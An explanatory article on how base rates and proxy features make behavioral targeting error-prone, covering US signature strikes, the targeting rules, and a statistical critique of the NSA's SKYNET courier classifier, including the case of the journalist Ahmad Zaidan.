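# How proxy features and base rates turn classifier errors into lethal targeting errors

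## What were signature strikes, and in what sense did they classify people?

A signature strike is an attack on people whose identity is unknown, chosen because their behavior or circumstances match a pattern, or "signature", associated with fighters. The United States carried out such attacks with drones in Pakistan from about 2008 and later in Yemen, during the campaign against al-Qaeda and allied groups that followed September 11, 2001. Drone crews and analysts could watch a group of men for days, noting where they drove, whom they met and whether they carried weapons, without learning their names. The men became targets if what the crews and analysts saw matched the signature.

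Choosing targets this way is a form of classification. A classifier is any procedure, human or automated, that sorts cases into categories from observed features. Spam filters and doctors reading X-rays both do this. In the drone campaigns, people did most of the sorting. Armed forces have since handed part of it to software, but the same difficulty remains because sensors can rarely observe the fact that makes someone a lawful target.

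### Named and unnamed targets

The alternative to a signature strike is a personality strike, which targets a particular, named person. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller contrasted the two in a lecture that UCLA reported, with the 2011 killing in Yemen of the American-born preacher Anwar al-Awlaki as the example of a personality strike. Heller (2013) wrote in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* that signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* said more cautiously that attacks on unknown militants reportedly may account for most strikes. The cautious claim is safer because the Obama administration had not then spoken publicly about the practice, and reporters had learned of it mostly from anonymous officials.

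A single attack can have features of both types. On November 3, 2002, a CIA drone destroyed a vehicle in Yemen carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, a suspect in the bombing of the warship USS Cole, and five other men. An American analyst had just recognized al-Harithi's voice on an intercepted call. In *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Zenko calls this the first signature strike because the CIA did not know who else was in the car. By the definition above, it was a personality strike, since the CIA was targeting a man it had identified. But the other five were hit because they were in the car with him.

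### Where, when and by whom

The geographer Derek Gregory dates the drone program from that attack and its extension to Pakistan from June 18, 2004. In *Dirty Dancing* (2016), he describes a campaign that first targeted al-Qaeda's leaders, then Taliban commanders and foot soldiers, and then unnamed people whose "pattern of life" looked suspicious.

That last step came in early 2008, under President George W. Bush. According to New York Times reporting that Zenko quotes, new rules let operators strike convoys that had the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, without confirming who was inside, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. That summer Bush loosened the rules again, to what one official called a "reasonable man" standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." In 2010 the Los Angeles Times reported that President Obama had kept this wider authority,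 in a story quoted in emptywheel's blog post *“Pattern of Life” Drone Strikes* (2010).

Obama seems to have learned what the authority meant only after taking office. In the journalist Daniel Klaidman's account, which Zenko relays, the CIA's deputy director explained that the agency could see many military-age males linked to terrorist activity, "but we don't necessarily know who they are." Obama objected, then let the practice continue in Pakistan. In April 2012 he authorized the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) to carry out signature strikes in Yemen. Officials said the Yemen rules were tighter and required signs of a plot against Americans, but ProPublica cited experts who thought some of the strikes had hit purely local militants.

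In Afghanistan, the United States carried out attacks based on behavior as part of a ground war. *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a RAND Corporation study by Davis, McNerney and Greenberg, includes among these a February 2010 attack in which helicopter gunships and a Predator drone fired on a convoy of suspected Taliban vehicles and killed at least 15 unarmed civilians.

Signature strikes continued after two later policy reviews. In May 2013 Obama approved the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), which set rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Officials said the directive contained language meant to curb signature strikes and eventually end them, according to The Express Tribune's *Double standards?*, but PolitiFact (2015) found no public promise by Obama to do either. The document has a section on lethal force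 against "terrorist targets other than identified" high-value terrorists. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its “Playbook” For Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) interprets that section as covering signature strikes. This interpretation is plausible but not certain, because parts of the text are redacted and the examples left visible are objects, such as vehicles carrying improvised bombs.

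The CIA's campaign in Pakistan was exempt from the new rules. Zenko (2015), in *Obama’s Drone Strikes Reforms Don’t Apply to 46 Percent*, counted 96 drone strikes in the two years after the rules, 44 of them in Pakistan, where the agency could still target unknown people who posed no imminent threat to the United States. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded signature strikes in both countries in the first half of 2015, in a report now available as Airwars' *Drone war report, January* (2015).

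The second review led to the White House's *Executive Order 13732* (July 2016), which dealt with civilian casualties before and after strikes. A month later, a lawsuit forced the release of the 2013 rules, and the section on unidentified targets was still in place. Davis and colleagues found that the published standards did not make clear whether signature strikes were ruled out. The White House (2017) replaced the 2013 rules under President Trump, and the Biden administration announced its own rules in *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (White House, 2022).

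The closest current parallel is the American military's campaign, begun in September 2025, of attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said Pentagon briefers told her they did not need to identify the people aboard, only to show a connection to a listed organization or an affiliate, according to The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* (2025). The order behind the campaign calls for "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members or affiliates, according to a Washington Post account quoted by Responsible Statecraft. Isacson and Walsh (2026) point out in *Killing Spree* that "affiliate" could include people several steps removed from any criminal group.

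*The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) reports the toll of the first year. The monitoring group Airwars had identified 26 of those dead by name, according to The Intercept (2026). The strikes have continued, and one on November 30 killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026). U.S. Southern Command maintains that every target meets the Justice Department's legal criteria. Experts in the laws of war respond that the military may not deliberately target civilians, even suspected criminals, who pose no imminent threat of violence. The dispute is therefore about whether the target category is lawful, as well as who belongs in it.

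### From surveillance to strike

The best-documented targeting procedure, which JSOC used in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, was designed for named people. According to a Pentagon study that The Intercept obtained, intelligence staff built a case against an individual and condensed it into a summary they called a "baseball card". The file then went through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense and committees of the National Security Council to the president. After approval, the task force had 60 days to find the person and reach "near certainty" that he was present, based on two forms of intelligence with none contradicting them, in a place where it expected little harm to bystanders. The regional command, the ambassador and the CIA station chief then had to agree to the strike.

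Even this procedure involves classification, because someone must judge that the voice on a phone or the figure on a screen belongs to the man described in the file. Accurate identification was a critical problem in the region, according to the Pentagon study.

A signature strike starts without a named target, so there is no file on an individual to approve. The 2013 rules outline what was approved instead. An agency that wanted authority to kill people other than identified leaders had to submit a plan stating which types of targets would qualify and describing its internal process for nominating and approving them. The president approved the plan, and the agency then decided who fit those types. As The Intercept reads the rules, the White House took part in a particular strike only if officials disagreed about it.

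Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the campaign consisted of signature strikes. At the end of June 2012, JSOC had 16 authorized targets in Yemen, yet at least 54 reported American attacks killed at least 293 people there over 2011 and 2012. The Intercept suggests that signature strikes may explain part of the gap. Bystanders, missed shots and the CIA's separate target list would also explain some of it.

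Suppose a drone follows three trucks of armed men toward the Afghan border, a pattern that officials cited to reporters. The trucks, rifles and direction of travel are proxy features, which are observable things used in place of the fact that matters, membership of an armed group. An analyst infers from them that the men are "fighters", and someone then decides that the evidence is strong enough to act on. An automated classifier flags any score above a numerical cut-off, called the threshold. Human analysts use thresholds expressed in words, ranging from a low one like "if it seemed reasonable" to a high one like "near certainty". The published rules attach no figure to either, so outsiders can't tell how often a judgment of near certainty was allowed to be wrong.

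The 2013 rules also required near certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt, but this second condition was not fully independent of the first. The rules defined non-combatants as people who may not lawfully be attacked, and excluded anyone targetable as part of a belligerent party. Once an analyst had classed the men in the trucks as fighters, their deaths no longer counted against the second condition, so one wrong inference could satisfy both.

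Signature strikes often classified a place and applied its label to everyone inside. In January 2015 the CIA struck a compound in Pakistan. According to Davis and colleagues, intelligence had assessed with "high confidence" that al-Qaeda operatives were using it. The strike killed four suspected militants and two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whom nearly continuous surveillance had not detected.

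### Right and wrong decisions

For any one person, a decision to flag or not to flag can come out in four ways.

| | Really a lawful target | Not a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Correct flag | False alarm |
| **Not flagged** | Miss | Correctly left alone |

The base rate is the share of screened people who belong to the category sought. In the table, this is the left-hand column's total divided by the total number of people. Screened people include everyone the classifier looks at, even the farmers and traders whom a drone follows for an hour and then stops following. The miss rate is the share of people in the category whom the classifier fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of people outside the category whom it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who actually belong to the category.

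The false-alarm rate and the positive predictive value both depend on the number of false alarms, but they compare it with different groups. A villager living under the drones would want to know the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a civilian is flagged. Anyone asking what share of the dead were fighters needs the positive predictive value. Lowering the threshold catches more fighters but also flags more civilians.

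Filling in the table requires knowing the truth about each person, and after a strike on unidentified people, often nobody knows it. Those who train or score a classifier therefore tend to use a proxy label, a stand-in for the truth such as presence on an existing watchlist. When the classifier repeats the watchlist's mistakes, they are counted as correct. The United States also used a proxy label when it counted military-age males killed in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence cleared them.

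A correct flag does not require knowing who the person is. In June 2015, a strike in Yemen based on patterns of suspected militant activity killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. According to Davis and colleagues, the attackers did not know whom they were targeting. Defenders of signature strikes could cite such cases, and The Express Tribune reported that signature strikes had killed more of al-Qaeda's leaders than strikes aimed directly at those leaders. This is evidence that some flags were correct, but it does not establish how many were false alarms.

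### Who may lawfully be attacked

Under the law of armed conflict, lawful targets include fighters in an armed group and civilians while they are taking direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross's guidance, as Davis and colleagues summarize it, distinguishes people with a continuous combat function in a group from those who have merely joined in a specific hostile act. Being related to a fighter does not make someone a lawful target, nor does being a "military-age male," which is a judgment based on appearance, not a legal category. A camera can record a person's age, company and movement, but not their function in an organization. The legal question behind signature strikes, as Davis and colleagues put it, is therefore when, if ever, a "probabilistic determination" of threat and affiliation justifies an attack.

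Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. In the terms of the table, the default is "not flagged", and whoever wants to move a person into the upper row must justify it. The article sets no threshold for how much doubt triggers this rule. It also had limited direct legal force in the drone campaigns, because the protocol mainly covers wars between states and the United States has signed but never ratified it. Outside armed conflict the standard is stricter, because human rights law permits a state to kill only when that is necessary to protect life and no other means, such as capture, would work.

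A mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful. Legality depends on what the attackers reasonably believed from the information available to them at the time, after taking feasible steps to check it. After the 2010 convoy attack in Afghanistan, the Predator crew recognized the dead as civilians and remarked that there had been "no way to tell" from where they sat. Lawyers and investigators have to judge whether the crew's earlier belief was reasonable, but the people in the convoy were false alarms either way.

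## Why can a system with a very low false-alarm rate be wrong about most of the people it flags?

Suppose an armed force screens all 100,000 adults in a district, of whom 500 are fighters and the rest are civilians. Its classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians.

The classifier flags 450 of the 500 fighters. It also flags 1% of the 99,500 civilians, or 995 people. Of the 1,445 people flagged, 450 are fighters, so the positive predictive value is about 31%. If the force attacked everyone on the list, more than two-thirds of its targets would be civilians.

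Civilians outnumber fighters 199 to 1 in this district, so a tiny percentage of the civilians is more people than a large percentage of the fighters. Other performance measures hide this. The classifier sorts 98,955 of the 100,000 adults correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, although a rule that flagged nobody would score 99.5%. The classifier is also almost always right about the people it doesn't flag, since only 50 of those 98,555 adults are fighters. An error rate, such as the 10% that journalists reported for Israel's Lavender system, means little unless we know which group it is a percentage of.

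### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem, which carries the name of an 18th-century English clergyman, gives the positive predictive value of any classifier. To derive it, take the people who are both fighters and flagged, and work out their share of the population in two ways. Starting from the fighters, it is the base rate multiplied by the detection rate, which is the share of fighters flagged (one minus the miss rate). Starting from the flags, it is the share of all people flagged multiplied by the positive predictive value. Both products describe the same people, so they are equal. Dividing by the share of all people flagged gives:

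positive predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (share of all people flagged)

The share flagged is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

share flagged = (base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

In the invented district, correct flags make up 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045 of the population and false flags make up 0.995 × 0.01 = 0.00995. The share of flags that are correct is therefore 0.0045 / 0.01445, which is again 31%. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) derives the same formula for medical screening, where patients with a disease take the place of fighters.

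The theorem is easier to work out mentally in its odds form. The odds that a flagged person is a fighter equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. This ratio measures how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a given fighter than a given civilian. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90, so odds of 1 to 199 become 90 to 199, which is again a probability of 31%.

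The mathematician Marco Pollanen (2026) turns this into a minimum standard in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the likelihood ratio must be at least the ratio of people outside the category to people inside it. The invented classifier has a likelihood ratio of 90 but would need 199. If its miss rate stayed at 10%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.45% to meet the standard.

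Pollanen studies the software that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial. Between 2% and 5% of defendants are rearrested for a violent felony in that period. At a rate of 3%, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and the published evidence suggests that current tools reach between 2 and 6. On those figures, between 6% and 16% of the flags would be right. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores cannot help. If an engineer relabels a score of 0.9 as 0.3 to match the observed frequency of violence, the same people remain above the same cut-off. To make a larger share of its flags correct, the agency has to find better information or raise the threshold and accept more misses.

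*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a breast cancer screening test that detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. The paper reports that even physicians, when asked for this percentage (the positive predictive value), often give the detection rate instead, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. A commander who hears "1% false alarms" and concludes that a flagged man is 99% certain to be a fighter is making a version of this mistake.

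### The share of fighters among the people screened

With the classifier held fixed, its positive predictive value depends entirely on who passes in front of it:

| Fighters per 100,000 people screened | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 500 | 450 | 995 | 31% |
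| 50 | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% |

If half the people present are fighters, as might be true on a battlefield, about 99% of the classifier's flags are correct. If an army tested it there and then used it over a market town, where few people are fighters, most of its flags could be wrong even if the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

A defender of signature strikes can fairly answer that drone crews watched particular roads and compounds because of earlier intelligence, rather than screening whole districts at random. That selection can raise the base rate among the people they watched well above the district's. Balayla likewise argues that once a doctor has a reason to suspect a disease in a patient, its frequency in the general population is the wrong starting figure.

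But the earlier intelligence has to be sound and rest on something other than the signature. If analysts choose a compound because armed men visit it, and then flag the visitors because they are armed, they have counted the same fact twice.

A search for something rare can still be reliable if its false-alarm rate is much lower than the base rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) uses forensic DNA as a contrasting case. The chance that an innocent person matches a standard DNA profile is about one in a trillion or less. Even if only one person in a million could be the culprit, a match is still overwhelmingly likely to be right.

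Behavioral features rarely come close to that. Pollanen imagines a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as visits to suspicious places, and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each fact. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226, because any 15 of the 1,000 facts are enough and the average innocent person matches five by chance. The chance of matching 15 facts chosen in advance is far lower, about 3 in 10^35.

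That calculation assumes that matches are independent, but in practice they often aren't. A man who drives the same road every week matches every suspicious place along it, so his matches cluster and high totals become more common. People also differ in how often they come near the places being watched. In the same model, if a group's routine doubles its average number of chance matches from five to ten, about 8% of its innocent members, or more than 80,000 per million, reach the threshold of 15. A national false-alarm rate is an average, so it can greatly understate the rate for people who live along the routes that interest analysts.

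### When a second check helps

Agencies seldom act on a single flag. Suppose a second check on the 1,445 flagged people has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Although its false-alarm rate is higher than the first check's, it keeps only about 100 of the 995 civilians, along with 405 of the 450 fighters, which raises the positive predictive value from 31% to about 80%. But the two checks together miss 95 of the district's 500 fighters, compared with 50 for the first check alone.

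The improvement depends on conditional independence, which means that among civilians, a false flag on the first check doesn't make a false flag on the second more likely, and among fighters, the same holds for correct flags. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, illustrate this with a woman named Carol and her dog. Carol is usually home after 6 p.m., and the dog seldom barks when she is there. Once you know whether she is home, knowing the hour doesn't help you predict the barking, so the two clues can be multiplied together. Each clue alone gives a 60% chance that Carol is home, and the two together give 77%.

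Now suppose the second check relies on the same feature as the first. Software flags a phone because of its travel pattern, and an analyst confirms the flag by looking at a map of the same journeys. Everyone the software flagged also looks suspicious on the map, so all 1,445 people stay on the list. The positive predictive value remains 31%, although each file now records two positive checks.

Most real checks fall in between. If the second check repeated the first one's mistake for half of the 995 civilians and was independent for the other half, about 547 civilians would stay on the list, along with 405 fighters. About 43% of the people left on the list would be fighters, compared with 80% if the checks were fully independent.

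*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* scores a pair of veterinary tests 1 if they misdiagnose exactly the same animals and 0 if they share no more errors than chance would produce. Tests that work on similar principles tend to share more errors. Repeating a single test can also repeat its errors. Balayla calculates how many positive results in a row a doctor needs to reach a chosen level of confidence, but warns that the results may not be independent if the test is repeated under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person reading it. Following up with a different kind of test is better than repeating the same one.

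Two different kinds of evidence can produce the same error if one innocent fact explains both. A journalist who interviews militants travels to where they live and appears in their call records, so the job produces a match in both location data and call data, even though these are separate observations.

### The NSA's search for couriers

The clearest public record of this kind of screening is *SKYNET* (2012), a June 5 presentation from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States. Al-Qaeda's leaders avoided phones and sent messages by courier, and the CIA found Osama bin Laden by tracking one of those couriers. NSA analysts wanted to find others, so they asked whether software given the phones of a handful of known couriers could pick out more phones that "behave similarly". The former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept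 (2015) published them.

The analysts worked with metadata, which records when, where and with whom a phone communicated, but not the content of the calls. They scanned about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each phone, they computed 80 features describing its daily routine, contacts and travel. One was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, since couriers traveled more than most people.

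They had seven known courier phones. To test a method, they set one aside, built the classifier from the other six, and checked how high the excluded phone scored. They repeated this for each of the seven. They also drew 100,000 random phones from Pakistan and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

The analysts' first method averaged the couriers' features into a single profile and scored every other phone by its distance from that profile. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it flagged 20% of the random phones using all 80 features and 43% using only features of outgoing activity. Choosing phones at random until half the couriers were caught would have flagged about 50%. Earlier experiments had produced better results, but performance fell when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest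 intelligence partners.

The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a phone used more than 30 towers last month, and the next whether it made fewer than five calls. The answers lead to a verdict of "courier" or "not courier". The computer chooses the questions that best separate the examples it has been given. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in those examples, so the computer builds hundreds of trees, each from a random sample of the examples, and chooses each question from a random selection of features. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as "courier".

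The random forest did much better, with a false-alarm rate of 0.18% at a 50% miss rate. The analysts then searched NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier" and added phones mentioned in those reports to the training examples. After that, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or one ordinary phone in 12,500.

### How many of SKYNET's flags would be right?

A false-alarm rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones produces about 99,000 false flags, and a rate of 0.008% produces about 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan, and the agency may not have known either. The table uses trial figures of 100 and 1,000 couriers, with one phone each. At a 50% miss rate, the classifier finds 50 of the 100 couriers, or 500 of the 1,000.

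| False-alarm rate | False flags | Flags that are right, with 100 couriers | Flags that are right, with 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% (about 1 in 2,000) | 0.5% (about 1 in 200) |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% (about 1 in 90) | 10% |

The better version has a likelihood ratio of 6,250, far higher than any in the courtroom example. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, about nine in ten of the system's flags would still be wrong. Half would be right only if there were about 8,800 couriers.

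Some press accounts said the 0.008% rate meant about 15,000 innocent people, because they multiplied it by Pakistan's whole population, then about 182 million. The NSA scanned 55 million phones, so the right figure is about 4,400. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* give a larger figure, 99,000, which uses the right population but is for the earlier version of the classifier. The 4,400 and 99,000 figures count phones, and some people carry more than one.

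All of these totals are also hypothetical because they describe what would happen if the NSA flagged every phone above the threshold that catches half the couriers, and nothing in the slides indicates that it did. The analysts looked at the 100 and the 500 highest-scoring phones. A shorter list uses a stricter threshold and should contain a larger share of real couriers, but the number of couriers limits that share. If Pakistan had 100 courier phones, at least 400 of the top 500 would belong to other people, even with a perfect ranking.

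### Seven couriers and a borrowed answer key

The false-alarm rates are based on very little evidence. With seven couriers, a 50% miss rate means roughly that the threshold is set at the middle courier's score. In a test on 100,000 random phones, a false-alarm rate of 0.18% means that 180 phones scored above the threshold, and 0.008% means that eight did. Both rates could have been quite different if the middle courier had scored a little lower. Seven cases are also far too few to estimate a miss rate accurately.

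The seven couriers the NSA already knew about may also not have resembled the ones it had yet to find. If several of the seven served the same leaders or drove the same route, hiding one and using the others to find him was a fairly easy test. A courier who took buses on another route, or left his phone at home, might never score highly.

The assumption that all the random phones were innocent was a smaller problem. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about two courier phones. One of the eight apparent false alarms might then have been a real courier, which would make the classifier look slightly worse than it was.

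The added training phones are a bigger problem, because they carried a proxy label. Someone can appear in a report that contains the word "courier" without being a courier, since the report might mention a relative, a driver or a suspect whom the analysts later cleared. The NSA team also kept only phones with what it called "interesting" travel patterns, so the classifier, which measured travel, learned from examples that people had selected partly for their travel. The slides don't show whether these phones also served as test cases. If they did, part of the drop from 0.18% to 0.008% came from an easier test.

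The analysts also computed the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranking, so higher is better. Adding the new phones lowered it slightly, from about 1/10 to 1/14. With so few couriers, this drop may be due to chance, but so may some of the improvement in the false-alarm rate.

The analysts had no list of true couriers for checking the full scan of 55 million phones, so they counted "tasked" phones, those already under surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500, where a random selection would have produced 0.64, and concluded that they were "on the right track".

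A 33-fold increase over chance is evidence that the ranking carried some information, but it doesn't measure how many flags were right. The baseline of 0.64 implies that the NSA was already watching roughly 70,000 phones in Pakistan, far more than any plausible number of al-Qaeda couriers. The part of the list that The Intercept could read included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The test counted a high score for any of them as a success. Some of the other 479 phones may have belonged to couriers the agency had never noticed, but the test provided no way to distinguish those from false alarms.

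The count may also be circular. The number of tasked phones in the top 500 rose from five to 21 once the training data included phones from the NSA's own reports. Those phones were presumably more likely than most to be under surveillance. If the analysts left the training phones in the ranking, some of the 21 may be phones the classifier was trained on.

### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. According to the analysts, he probably owned the highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore. Some retellings say the phone had the highest score in the whole country, but the analysts did not report that. The slide labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, gives his number in a government database of terrorism suspects, and lists Al Jazeera as his employer.

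Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had reported on al-Qaeda and the Taliban for years and had interviewed bin Laden several times. Letters recovered from bin Laden's house show that bin Laden dealt with him cautiously, as a journalist. Bin Laden wanted Zaidan's questions for a planned documentary but worried that American agencies might be following Zaidan without his knowledge. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan pointed out that he had published every interview he did and lived openly in Islamabad, where anyone with an objection could have come to ask him.

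SKYNET was right to flag Zaidan if it was searching for people in contact with al-Qaeda's leaders, but he was apparently a false alarm if it was searching for couriers or members. Checking the watchlist could not settle the matter. Zaidan already had a number in that database before the software scored him, so the check would have seemed to confirm the result. The presentation gives no evidence for the listing, and the government declined to explain it to The Intercept.

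### Did the scores lead to strikes?

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that there were too few known terrorists to train and test such a model. He added that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was "completely bullshit".

That second charge is conditional, and the slides partly answer it. The analysts held out each known courier before testing on it, but it is unclear from the slides whether they measured false alarms on the same 100,000 random phones they used for training. If they did, the model had already been trained to label those phones innocent, and the false-alarm rate for the other 55 million would be higher than the one they measured. Ball gave SC Magazine a more measured criticism, which the evidence in the slides supports. He called random forests a good method but judged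 the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

The main reply to the critics is that SKYNET was an experiment. The NSA team called its results preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done. A courier is also valuable to an intelligence agency mainly because it can follow him, and killing him would make that impossible. No public evidence shows that SKYNET's output alone ever led to a strike. Suspicion persists because metadata did contribute to targeting more generally. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other leaked documents described using phone tracking to identify drone targets.

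Zaidan sued in 2017, arguing that his appearance in the SKYNET slides had put him on the government's list of people to kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim because he had not plausibly alleged a link between SKYNET's list and the kill list. His complaint did not identify anyone flagged by SKYNET whom the United States had then targeted. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that the court found the claim too speculative to amount to an injury. The judge ruled on Zaidan's allegations before either side had to produce evidence, so the decision does not establish that the NSA kept SKYNET's results away from targeting.

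A second set of NSA slides, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), gives some idea of what followed a high score. The courier classifier was one of many tools, and others searched for phones that only received calls, changed SIM cards often or made overnight trips. A "human in the loop" then read travel reports and decided which phones deserved attention. Analysts also checked whom the traveler met and called.

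If reviews like these were independent, they could have corrected most of the errors. With 100 real couriers, the better version of the classifier gives 50 correct flags and 4,400 false ones. One independent check that missed 10% of the couriers and wrongly confirmed 10% of the other people would raise the share of correct flags from 1% to about 9%. A second would raise it to 48% and a third to 89%, leaving about 36 couriers and four other people on the list. But an analyst who reads travel reports is judging much the same journeys that produced the score. Checking contacts adds new information about a truck driver who happens to work the Peshawar to Lahore road, but it would not have cleared Zaidan, whose job required him to call the people the NSA was looking for.

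## Why did civilians fit the behavioral signatures?

A feature helps to identify fighters only if it is much more common among them than among the civilians who live nearby. Suppose that 95% of the fighters in a valley carry rifles and so do 80% of the other men. The likelihood ratio of a rifle is then 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. If one man in ten is a fighter, seeing a man with a rifle raises the chance that he is a fighter from 10% to about 12%. In a town where only 5% of the other men carried rifles, it would raise the chance to 68%.

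Heller said in a lecture reported by UCLA that nearly all men in Yemen are armed. Nobody has published comparable figures for signatures other than carrying weapons, so judging those signatures means asking who else in the same place would have matched them.

### The reported signatures

The American government never published its signatures. ProPublica compiled a list from what officials told reporters between 2008 and 2012, and Heller counted about 14. Some are strong evidence, such as one officials described in which unknown people were assembling a car bomb at a compound. Civilians almost never do that, so the likelihood ratio is very high, provided the observers are right about what they see.

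The list of signatures also includes "terrorist training camps," a label that may cover civilians too. In December 2009, the first strike in Yemen that Obama reportedly authorized hit an alleged al-Qaeda camp in the village of al-Majala, killing 14 women and 21 children, according to The Intercept (2014). Even if fighters were at the site, "camp" poorly described many of the people living there.

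"Large groups of armed men", which a senior intelligence official mentioned to the Associated Press in 2012, is a much weaker signature. Where most men own rifles, any large gathering of men, such as a wedding party or a village council, fits this description. Wedding guests who arrive together in trucks also form a convoy. An analyst who treats the rifles, the group and the trucks as three pieces of evidence counts one event three times.

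Civilians could also match a signature that looks more specific, travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, because a compound in rural Pakistan or Yemen is often a walled family home that relatives, neighbors and traders visit. The signature's accuracy depends on the quality of the evidence about the building and the share of its visitors who are fighters.

"Consorting with known militants" has a similar weakness, because elders, officials and journalists have to deal with armed groups where those groups hold power. The reporter Jeremy Scahill told Democracy Now! (2015) that an American drone had killed a Yemeni politician who had been trying to negotiate with al-Qaeda. Scahill thought it likely that Yemen's government, which regarded the man as an opponent, had supplied the intelligence. Because a negotiator has to meet militants, the politician would have matched the signature even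 if nobody had lied about him.

Age and sex are the weakest features. Even if every fighter is a man, about half of civilian adults are men too, so learning that an adult is male can at most double the odds that he is a fighter. Age adds little if the range is wide. Zenko notes that soldiers in parts of Afghanistan could require "fighting-age males" to undergo biometric scans, and that the term covered males aged 15 to 70.

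When an interviewer asked who could be hit, Cameron Munter, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, gave a narrower range: "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". He added that one man's combatant was another man's "chump who went to a meeting", according to Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013).

In May 2013 the White House denied that it considered all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. *Sex and Drone Strikes* points out that the denial left open whether being male could be part of a signature. By August 2014, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had named 701 people killed in Pakistan, 579 of them male. That figure can't settle the question, because men also do most of the fighting and reporters may learn women's names less often.

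### Phones as stand-ins for people

The military needs to know who is carrying a phone, but the unique number used to track it identifies only the SIM card. Phone tracking therefore only seems to avoid the problem of vague behavior.

A former drone operator for JSOC told The Intercept that operators went after targets' phones rather than the targets themselves. The operator said that some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to them, while others did not know they were being tracked and lent their phones to friends, spouses or children. Some Taliban leaders collected everyone's SIM cards at a meeting, mixed them in a bag and handed them out at random. Equipment on the drone could locate a phone to within about 30 feet, but it could not show who was holding it.

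Analysts could also attach a phone number to the wrong person from the start. Scahill (2015), in *The Drone Papers*, quotes an anonymous intelligence source who had come across a "stunning" number of such errors. Sometimes, the source said, analysts followed a "really hot target" for months or years before discovering that the phone had been his mother's the whole time. The source gave no names or dates and did not say whether this mistake ever led to a strike. It would have been hard to catch because a mother who lives with her son spends the night at the same address and calls many of the same relatives, so her phone's location and contacts would seem to confirm that it was his.

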